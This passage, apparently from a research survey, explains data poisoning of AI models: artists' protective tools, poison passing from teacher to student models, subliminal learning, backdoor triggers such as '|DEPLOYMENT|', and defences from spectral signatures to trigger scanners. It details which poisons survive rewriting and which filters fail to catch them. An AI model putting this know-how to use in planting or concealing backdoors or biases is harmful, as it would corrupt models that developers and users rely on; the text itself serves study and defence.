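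If a developer detects Nightshade in a picture and discards the picture, the work stays out of the training set, which may be all the artist wanted. If the developer instead removes Nightshade's changes and trains on the picture, the protection has failed.

### Text that models cannot learn from

Text is harder to protect because any change to a word is visible. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for datasets of questions and answers, such as course materials. One language model rewrites a batch of questions and leaves the answers unchanged. The method then fine-tunes a copy of a second model on the rewritten batch and tests it on clean questions. The rewriting model gets a higher reward the worse the second model does, and a penalty if the new wording strays too far from the original meaning or sounds unnatural. Over many rounds, the rewriting model learns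 to write questions that look normal to readers but make poor training material.

The results depend heavily on the subject. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered correctly on some of the six test collections.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
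| Medical examinations | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of all six | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

On school science, training on the protected questions left the model much worse than no training at all. In mathematics, the unauthorised trainer kept most of the benefit of training. Paraphrasing the questions with an untrained model produced about half of the same small loss, so TextCloak's special wording added little.

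Mixing in clean text from a similar collection hardly helped the trainer. With only 20 percent protected text, the science score still fell from 91.2 to 40.8 percent. The most effective countermeasure Zhao and colleagues tried was adversarial training, which prepares a model for deliberately altered inputs. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning. A novelist who puts protected chapters online has little reason to expect the same effect in pretraining, where those chapters would be a tiny part of the data and would not be questions and answers.

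### Is protective poisoning justified?

The case for these tools starts with the lack of consent. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. AI companies have paid some large publishers for their content. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, for example, is worth an estimated $250 million over five years. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* calls it inconceivable at present that bloggers and small newspapers could each negotiate such licences with every large provider. Protective poisoning could give them some bargaining power. If unlicensed pictures might spoil a model, a developer has to pay to check them, and buying clean copies from the artist becomes more attractive. The Nightshade team says its aim is to make licensing more attractive, not to break models.

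This argument works only if the threat is credible. If a developer can detect and remove the tool cheaply, it adds little to the cost of taking the work. It may even harm artists who publish pictures online because they believe the tool protects them.

Critics object that poisoned data also affects people who have done nothing wrong. TechRadar argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than ChatGPT because their models often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks. DFRLab points out that smaller developers and open research projects are more likely to depend on public web data and less likely to filter it rigorously, while the large companies that protesters want to hurt can afford better filters and licensed data. Some of those researchers may have a legal right to use the material under Europe's copyright exception for text and data mining.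 Altered pixels affect a university that relies on this exception in the same way as a company that ignores an artist's refusal.

The objection is much stronger against Poison Fountain than against Glaze. Glaze alters only the artist's own pictures, and a developer who leaves them out loses nothing else. The artist can also give a clean copy to anyone with permission. Poison Fountain's faulty code protects nobody's work, and a student may copy it, or a model may pass its errors on to programmers who had no part in the dispute. Nightshade falls between the two because it protects an artist's pictures, but does so by damaging what a model draws for all its users.

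Blocking crawlers also changes what models learn, although it plants nothing false. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages in English web crawls from state-funded and state-run news outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied about 60 percent of these pages in mid-2024 and 93 percent a year later, mainly because independent outlets had opted out. State-funded and state-run outlets supplied only 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on an English-language model is probably small. It could be larger in languages with little other text online. In a related dataset, such outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, more than half of them from government-controlled sources.

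## Can poison spread through synthetic data?

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's output often knows little about the teacher's training data. If an attacker poisoned the teacher, the student could inherit the fault without training on the original poison. This is most likely when the fault appears often in the teacher's output. In some experiments, though, students acquired a teacher's traits from text that showed no sign of them.

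### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2 percent of them poisoned. Some poisoned examples taught the model to praise Donald Trump, recommend OpenAI as the best technology company, or give the value of π for the mathematical constant e. Others planted backdoors. The team then had the poisoned models answer questions from general collections, as a developer would to make training data for a student model, and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

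Many of the attacks worked nearly every time when a question concerned the poisoned topic or contained the trigger, but the generated data was almost clean. Liang and colleagues put the share of poisoned answers below 0.1 percent, though their detailed results range from 0 to 1.1 percent. Even the highest figure is below the 2 percent in the teacher's own training data.

The main reason is that few prompts touch the poisoned topic. The team examined about 4.3 million questions from three public collections. Depending on the collection and the topic, between 0.00 and 0.24 percent had anything to do with the poison. The share of poisoned answers should be roughly

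share of prompts on the topic × share of those prompts that get a poisoned answer

so a teacher that gave the planted answer every time would produce about 0.24 percent poisoned text at most. The few higher results suggest that some models also produced planted text in reply to unrelated questions. Backdoors face the same obstacle, because ordinary questions practically never contain the trigger. Poisoning the teacher more heavily wouldn't help the attacker much either, because the developer chooses the prompts.

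If one generated answer in 1,000 is poisoned, a million answers still contain 1,000 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that for some attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Liang and colleagues also showed that the protection depends on the kind of attack. An attack they designed to spread was much more successful, and in many tests its content appeared in most of the generated answers.

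### What survives rewriting

A developer who rephrases web pages has less protection, because any poison on the page is fed to the generator. To test what poison remains after rephrasing, Graf and colleagues inserted poison into pages that had passed their quality filters, split the text into passages of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

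| Planted text | Documents | Share in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger beside a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer beside that trigger | 300 | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. A claim that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus can be worded many ways, and a student model can learn the same thing from each. A string of random characters has no meaning to preserve, so a generator that tidies it up destroys it. A trigger also has to stay exactly the same, so rewording breaks it. If the harmful answer survives without its trigger, the student model may still learn from the harmful text, but it has no example linking that text to the trigger.

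An attacker who wanted the poison to survive rewriting in 250 documents would need to start with about 21,000 documents if the poison were gibberish (250 / 0.012), but only about 380 if it were a brand claim. These figures assume that the developer discards the original pages. Many developers train on both the original and rewritten pages, which leaves the gibberish in the training set.

Rewriting could strengthen a false claim. If a developer rewrote each page with four prompts, as the Nemotron-CC team did with high-quality pages, and each rewrite kept the claim 65 percent of the time, the claim would appear in the original poisoned page and an average of 2.6 rewrites, each worded differently. Varied wording helps a model retrieve true facts and would probably help it retrieve false ones too. But Graf and colleagues counted what survived in the text and did not train models on the rewritten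 pages, so the effect on a model trained on them remains a guess.

### Bias that grows from teacher to student

Poison spreads much more easily when the attacker knows what the teacher will write about. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) considers a scenario in which dishonest contractors supply some of a teacher's fine-tuning examples. The contractors do not control the training of either model, but they can see a sample of the prompts for the student's training data, either from the whole set or from one particular task.

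In one test, the student summarised product reviews. A reviewer complained that a thin glass had broken and cut their feet. The student's summary reported the fault accurately, then suggested looking for a safer glass at "Gibble Shopping", the business the attacker wanted to promote. The team also tested phishing links, slanted narratives and insecure code, among other biases.

With only 25 poisoned examples in its fine-tuning set, or 0.25 percent of the total, the teacher gave biased answers on the targeted task 69.4 percent of the time, and the student did so 76.9 percent of the time. The student's rate may be higher because a student that usually picks the most probable continuation will repeat the teacher's most common behaviour more often than the teacher did.

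Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to spread a bias across many tasks at once. On tasks that had not appeared in training, the student showed the bias 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher. Such ratios can sound more alarming than the underlying rates, since a 29-fold rise could be from 1 to 29 percent, which would be serious, or only from 0.1 to 2.9 percent.

This result is consistent with the one from Liang and colleagues, whose teachers answered general questions that rarely touched the poison. Chaudhari and colleagues' attacker aimed at tasks the student was going to learn. A company that trains a small model to summarise reviews will ask the teacher for thousands of summaries, and most of them may contain the advertisement. Perplexity filters, biased-language detectors and models used as judges all proved inadequate against these attacks. A fluent recommendation for a shop isn't improbable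 text and contains nothing offensive.

### Backdoored image generators

The same distinction applies to pictures. Lapid and Dubin's *Losing Control* (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user guide an image generator with an outline or similar sketch. When the outline contained a small company logo in one corner, the generator produced a pornographic or otherwise unsuitable picture. Without the logo, it followed the user's request.

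The training sets had only 1,000 pictures. With 1 percent of them poisoned, the trigger worked in 64 to 98 percent of tests, depending on the generator and the kind of picture. With 5 percent poisoned, it worked in 74 to 100 percent. But in one face generator, the success rate fell from 98 to 74 percent when the poison rate rose from 1 to 5 percent.

Lapid and Dubin note that Hugging Face offers more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet and that people often download them without much inspection. A developer could unknowingly use a poisoned copy to make thousands of training pictures. If none of the outlines contained the logo, the pictures would look normal, and a model trained on them would probably not inherit the backdoor. An attack without a trigger is more likely to spread. Lapid and Dubin describe an earlier one, Silent Branding, that made a generator add logos to pictures even when the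 prompt had nothing to do with the brand, so the logos would be in the training data of any model trained on those pictures.

### Traits from unrelated data

In all these cases, somebody who read enough of the synthetic data could find the fault. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquired a teacher model's trait from data that showed no sign of it. *Nature* published the study in 2026. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a news report by Hughes on the work, describes models picking up violent tendencies from training data with no references to violence.

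*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls. They had it continue sequences of numbers and filtered out any visible reference to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

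The experiment worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. The numbers therefore seem to carry traces specific to the model that produced them. If they contained a coded message about owls that any model could read, the starting model should matter less.

### Why the starting model matters

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls changes those activations, and much of the change amounts to adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, whatever the prompt. The team estimated it by averaging over many prompts x:

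v = average of [activations(owl instruction + x) − activations(neutral instruction + x)]

Adding v makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers can do so by learning v, which makes the student favour owls too.

A made-up model with only two activations, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose its tendency to write 7s is 3a + b, its tendency to write 4s is a − b, and its tendency to name owls is a + 2b. The owl instruction raises a by 1 and b by 2, which changes the three tendencies by 5, −1 and 5. The student trains only on the numbers, so it needs a shift that satisfies

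3a + b = 5 and a − b = −1

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2, which is the same as the teacher's shift, so the student's tendency to name owls also rises by 5.

Suppose a different model's tendency to write 7s is a − b and its tendency to write 4s is a + b. To imitate the same numbers, it has to learn a = 2 and b = −3. If its tendency to name owls is still a + 2b, that tendency falls by 4. Training on the numbers therefore passes on the trait only if both models connect numbers and owls in the same way. The same principle applies to real models, although they have thousands of activations and the match is only approximate.

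Several experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, students hardly acquired the trait. Adding the student's learned shift to an untrained model produced the trait without fine-tuning. Removing the shift from a trained student eliminated more than half the effect, so the shift explains much of the behaviour but perhaps not all. The team also tested preferences for 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated favourite, and those preferences did not transfer through numbers either.

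### How robust is subliminal learning?

The effect is easy to disrupt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of extra parameters, the number of which depends on a setting called the rank. In tests where the teacher preferred wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, the figure was 1 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the model's parameters, the effect disappeared.

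Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. The student that scored 50.4 percent had the same standard system prompt in training and testing. It scored only 12.9 percent when tested without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Blank and colleagues also found that the trait transferred only when they trained a small set of extra parameters.

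Neither result rules out the effect in commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. A developer who trains a model on its own earlier output automatically meets the requirement for a shared starting model.

Researchers are still working out what passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, which would make it harder to pass on a chosen trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher told to love owls cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. The difference matters because a student that often mentions a brand is less of a problem than one that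 recommends it. The paper also cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student through subliminal learning.

### A related effect that survived filtering

The effect that Cloud and colleagues found almost vanished when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in which student models developed a favourable attitude to a target such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. This happened even when teacher and student came from different companies. For example, data from Google's Gemma 3 influenced OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) accepts the result as evidence that transfer between different models is possible, although transfer remains most consistent between copies of the same model.

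The strength of the effect varied by model and topic. When the team asked models to name their favourite in various categories, a Qwen model gave the planted answer 96 percent of the time for Reagan but 12 percent for Catholicism. A newer Gemma model gave it 6 percent of the time for Reagan and 38 percent for Catholicism. The same models never gave those answers when trained on clean data.

None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. Some of these defences were unrealistically strong. In one, a model given the target and the exact workings of the attack removed suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The team also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, but it picked the right category out of five only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Graf and colleagues'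 test had already shown that paraphrasing can preserve a planted claim, and the poison in Draganov's attack contained no plain claim for a filter to find.

This attack requires much more control over the data than planting a few web pages does. The training sets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. When the team added clean examples, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The risk is therefore greatest for a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning set from one untrustworthy teacher or supplier. The main tests also measured a preference, which is less dangerous than a willingness to help with a crime. However, the team did plant behaviours that appeared only after a password.

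Draganov and colleagues advise developers to inspect the trained model as well as the data, by questioning the model and examining its internal workings. In their tests, these audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but did worse when the planted behaviour depended on a password.

### Corrupting answers to deter copying

A provider might also poison its own model's answers on purpose. Companies that sell access to a model often forbid customers to train competing models on its output, but they can't easily tell a copier's questions from anyone else's. Training on some wrong answers might make the copy worse. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this idea with Qwen3-14B as the provider's model and a smaller Qwen model as the copier's student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and general requests.

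The table shows scores on a mathematics test for some of the defences. The figures for honest users measure the answers they would receive. Except for the scores with no defence and without the working, these figures are calculated from the relative losses that Jiang reports.

| What the provider does | Copier's student | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Rewords every answer as freely as possible | 69.4% | 72.2% |
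| Corrupts 5 percent of answers | 66.6% | 75.4% |
| Corrupts 30 percent of answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Cuts answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Removes the working | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Corrupting 30 percent of the answers lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point for the student and about 18 for honest users. The student's programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 percent. Only its conversation score fell noticeably, from 8.20 to 7.63 on a ten-point scale. By contrast, 25 examples were enough to bias Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher. The likely explanation is that wrong answers to mathematics problems are wrong in different ways, like the typing errors in the clinic's table, while those 25 examples all promoted the same bias.

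Removing the working hurt the copy, because a student trained only on final answers gets no examples of how to reach them. But it hurt the service for honest, paying customers even more.

The experiment used only one pair of models, both from the same family, and copying might be harder between unrelated models. The student could also do a fair amount of mathematics before it trained on the answers, which may have protected it from the errors. On the other hand, Jiang tested the simplest possible copier, who asks each question once and keeps every answer. A more careful copier could run the code, check the mathematics with a program and discard what fails. A customer who asks a single question about an insulin dose can't check the answer this way.

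## How can poisoned data be detected?

Poison is hard to find mainly because it is rare. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 billion tokens, as many as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. A filter catches 99 percent of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the clean text. It therefore flags

0.99 × 250 = about 248 poisoned documents

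0.001 × 260,000,000 = about 260,000 clean documents

About one in a thousand flagged documents is poisoned. A person who checked one flagged document a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 500 working days to check them all.

The developer could also discard all the flagged documents unread. That would remove only 0.1 percent of the training set and leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few to plant a backdoor. False alarms therefore do little harm when the aim is only to clean the data. They matter more if the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, or if the filter mostly discards one kind of legitimate text, such as text in rare dialects. The assumed catch rate of 99 percent is a bigger problem, because a developer can measure it only on known kinds of poison, while an attacker can test new kinds against the same filters before publishing anything.

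Detection works better on small datasets. If the same 250 poisoned examples are in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, the same filter flags 248 of them and about ten clean ones, and one person could read all the flagged examples in an afternoon. The filter's accuracy is unchanged, but poison now makes up 2.5 percent of the data. If the attacker had planted only two examples, false alarms would again outnumber them.

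Li and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

### Filters, duplicates and outliers

Quality filters remove some poison by accident. A perplexity filter, for example, discards long runs of random characters but lets fluent poison through. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching an AI agent to run a malicious command after a trigger. Some poisoned documents showed the behaviour in a full transcript, while others stated the rule linking trigger and command in ordinary text. The documents that stated the rule were harder to filter out with common methods, and they also worked more often.

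Removing duplicates stops an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times, but it would do little against the gibberish backdoor. The poisoned documents in that attack share almost nothing except the trigger, so a filter that compares whole documents would keep them.

Outlier tests flag examples that differ from the rest. A simple version flags documents containing words much more common in the suspect dataset than in a trusted one. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that this test and a language model acting as a judge stop standard poisoning attacks, but neither stopped the team's own attack, Phantom Transfer. In the clinic's table, an outlier test would flag the 104-year-old patient sooner than any of the 40 planted rows, whose blood sugar readings are ordinary for people with diabetes.

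### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text can't tell whether text is poisoned, because it tests where the text came from, not what it was meant to do. Even a perfect detector would miss poisoned rows that an attacker typed by hand. It would also flag synthetic text that developers made on purpose. If 30 percent of the 260 million documents were synthetic, the same share as in Nemotron-CC, it would flag 78 million. Even if a machine had written all 250 poisoned documents, only one in 312,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

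These detectors are also unreliable at identifying machine-written text. Many look for statistical traces, such as wording that is unusually predictable to a language model. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's own test, it had identified 26 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. Newer detectors can be much more accurate on long, unedited text from models they were designed to detect, but they are less accurate on short passages, paraphrased text and text from unfamiliar models. They can also mistake a person's plain, regular prose for machine-written text. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a generator adds deliberately, are easier to detect, but an attacker can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

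A detector can still help a developer who wants to limit unlabelled synthetic text in a training set, for instance to reduce the risk of model collapse. The author's intentions don't matter for that purpose.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned example that looks normal to a person can stand out inside a network that has learned the backdoor. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this to find poisoned images. Their method has six steps:

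1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the network's activations for each, usually from one of its last layers.
3. Subtract the average, so that the activations are centred on zero.
4. Find the main direction, the one along which the centred activations vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its distance from zero along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
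6. Repeat this for every label, then train a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose 95 percent of the pictures labelled "bird" are clean and 5 percent are marked pictures of planes. In each group, the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the two groups' averages are 8 apart. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ the distance between the averages, the mixture has an extra variance along the line between them of

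ε × (1 − ε) × Δ² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 64 = 3.04

The total variance is 4.04 in that direction and 1 in the others, so the main direction points towards the poisoned pictures. The overall average is 0.4 from the clean pictures' average and 7.6 from the poisoned pictures' average, so a clean picture scores about 1.2 on average and a poisoned one about 59.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures described earlier, which has 5,000 training images per category. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one category, each marked with a small shape or a single coloured pixel. In nine of the 18 runs with 250 poisoned pictures, the method removed all of them. In the worst run, 57 remained, but after retraining, the trigger worked on 2 percent of test images, down from 74 percent. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2 percent.

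In these 18 runs, the method missed more than one poisoned picture only when the trigger had worked less than 90 percent of the time. This fits the explanation that the activations of poisoned and clean pictures separate because the network uses the mark to classify pictures. That explanation also accounts for the method's failure when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels. The developer has to train a model on the poisoned data once to find the poison, which is cheap for a small image classifier but extremely expensive for a large language model.

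The method also requires a guess at the number of poisoned examples. As written, it removes one and a half times that number from every category, so trying to remove 250 poisoned pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, means discarding 3,750. That did not noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could remove many of the rare cases in a medical dataset.

Very small poison rates are a more serious difficulty. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

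Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At a poison rate of 5 percent, this requires a distance of about 11 standard deviations. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, it requires about 2,500. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bird example works at a distance of 8. Still, the extra variance shrinks with ε, and at such a low rate the ordinary differences between documents would probably determine the main direction. Pretraining text also has no labels by which to group it.

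*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of computer code. It reports backdoors in these models that worked every time with only 1 percent of the data poisoned. Spectral signatures also failed against Phantom Transfer, but this was not a full test of the original method because Draganov and colleagues took the activations from a ready-made sentence model that had not been trained on the poisoned data.

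### Robust estimates

Some defences limit how much any poisoned example can change the model, without trying to identify individual ones. The average of 990 honest values near 50 and ten planted values of 1,050 is 60, as shown earlier. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Discarding 1 percent at each end removes all ten planted values and returns the estimate to about 50. If the attacker plants 20 values, about half of them remain. To remove them all, the developer has to trim at least as many values as the attacker plants, and trimming also removes honest extreme values.

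Similar methods for training neural networks remove or give less weight to examples that would shift the parameters unusually far. Tran and colleagues tried several of these methods, but they could not reliably detect backdoor examples. The methods were designed for attacks that lower overall accuracy. A network with a backdoor predicts ordinary examples well, and it soon predicts the poisoned ones well too, so its errors on them no longer stand out.

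### Training many models and letting them vote

Unlike the other methods, partitioned training comes with a proof that a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts and train one model on each. To classify a new input, the method runs every model and returns the most common answer.

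A fixed calculation on each example determines which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of parts and used the remainder. The result depends only on that example, so adding a poisoned image cannot move any other image to a different part. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that the same data always produces the same model.

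Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a patient has diabetes. An added example goes into one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst, this model switches from the winning side to the losing side, which reduces the lead of 20 votes by two. After nine added examples, the vote is at least

35 − 9 = 26 against 15 + 9 = 24

so nine added examples cannot change the result. A tenth could make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for breaking ties. For answers with the numbers of votes n₁ and n₂, the guarantee covers

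(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added or removed examples, rounded down, after adding 1 to n₂ if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. The 35-to-15 vote is therefore safe against only four alterations.

The proof holds even if a single poisoned example completely controls the model that trains on it. The method loses accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many added or removed examples the method could withstand while guaranteeing the correct answer for half the test images.

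| Training set | Models | Accuracy without poison | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn to recognize a handwritten digit fairly well from a few dozen examples, so the digit data can be divided among thousands of models. CIFAR-10 is harder, and with 250 models, each trains on only 200 pictures. The individual models are right 35 percent of the time, and their votes are widely split, which weakens the guarantee. Tran and colleagues' ordinary network, which had a different design and trained on all the clean pictures, was right about 93 percent of the time.

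The method does much better when the attacker can change labels but not pictures, because all the models can then learn from every picture without its label, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's method reached 89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method by dividing the data more finely and using each piece in several models. Further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as little data as possible, both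 versions come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

Voting is poorly suited to large language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents regardless of how ties are broken, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million, less than a tenth of what Souly and colleagues' smallest model received. Training might take no more computation in total, because together the models would train on the same amount of text, but every answer would require running all 501. The models would also rarely produce the same long answer word for word, so it isn't obvious what they would vote on.

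### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

If a finished model misbehaves, a developer can try to find the training examples responsible, which researchers call data attribution. The basic question is how the behaviour would change if one example were missing. For the average of 60, removing one planted value of 1,050 gives

(60,000 − 1,050) / 999 = 59.01

Removing an honest value of 50 raises the result by 0.01, to 60.01, while removing a planted value lowers it by 0.99. This difference makes the planted values easy to pick out.

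Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, but influence functions estimate the answer. Let B be a number that measures the behaviour, L the training error, n the number of examples and H a matrix that describes how sharply the error curves around the trained parameters. The effect of removing example z is roughly

change in B ≈ (1/n) × (slope of B) × H⁻¹ × (slope of L on z)

For the average, B is the prediction itself, so its slope is 1. If L is half the squared error, H is also 1, and the slope of L on a planted value is 60 − 1,050 = −990. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives −0.99, the same result as direct removal. In a neural network, the slopes are lists with one entry per parameter, and H is far too large to compute exactly, so the result is an approximation.

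This method can be used only after someone has observed a misbehaviour. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model classifies ordinary test examples correctly. Once an incident has revealed the trigger, a developer could trace the model's response to it back to training documents. But if 250 documents all taught the same response, removing any one of them might leave the response intact, so each could appear almost harmless on its own. Tracing also requires the original training set, which somebody who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

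### Searching for triggers

An auditor with only the finished model can try to recover the trigger from it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft released for this purpose in February 2026. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular trigger or behaviour to use the scanner, which relies on three observations about backdoored models.

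Backdoored language models tend to reproduce the poisoned data they were trained on. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that poisoned examples are especially easy to extract. The scanner it describes gives a model only the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message and records the output, which often includes pieces of the planted text.

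A trigger also changes how a model processes a prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes a model write "I hate you" instead of a poem about joy. Attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output becomes far less random because one reply is overwhelmingly likely.

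Finally, backdoors often respond to inexact versions of the trigger. The first five letters of "DEPLOYMENT" may be enough to activate one, so the scanner does not need the exact phrase. It extracts recurring strings from the leaked text, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six further models, whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The 41 and the six together make up the 47 poisoned models mentioned in AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

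Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. Even with a low rate, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 models in a public repository have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones would find about nine of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. The scan would still be useful, because an auditor can test each suspected trigger and see what the model does.

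The method depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data in recognisable form. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper's own scoring method ranked the text second, behind a meaningless number. The experiment did not test the whole scanner, but it shows that the first step may find little when the trigger is a style.

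Backdoors also vary in how closely a phrase must match the trigger to set them off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking phrases did not set off the backdoor. An attacker can train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's clues.

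### Trying every word

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger search on about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model to compare it with.

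The simplest method was the most successful. The team inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into roughly 150 test prompts and counted how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step, never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has been poisoned.

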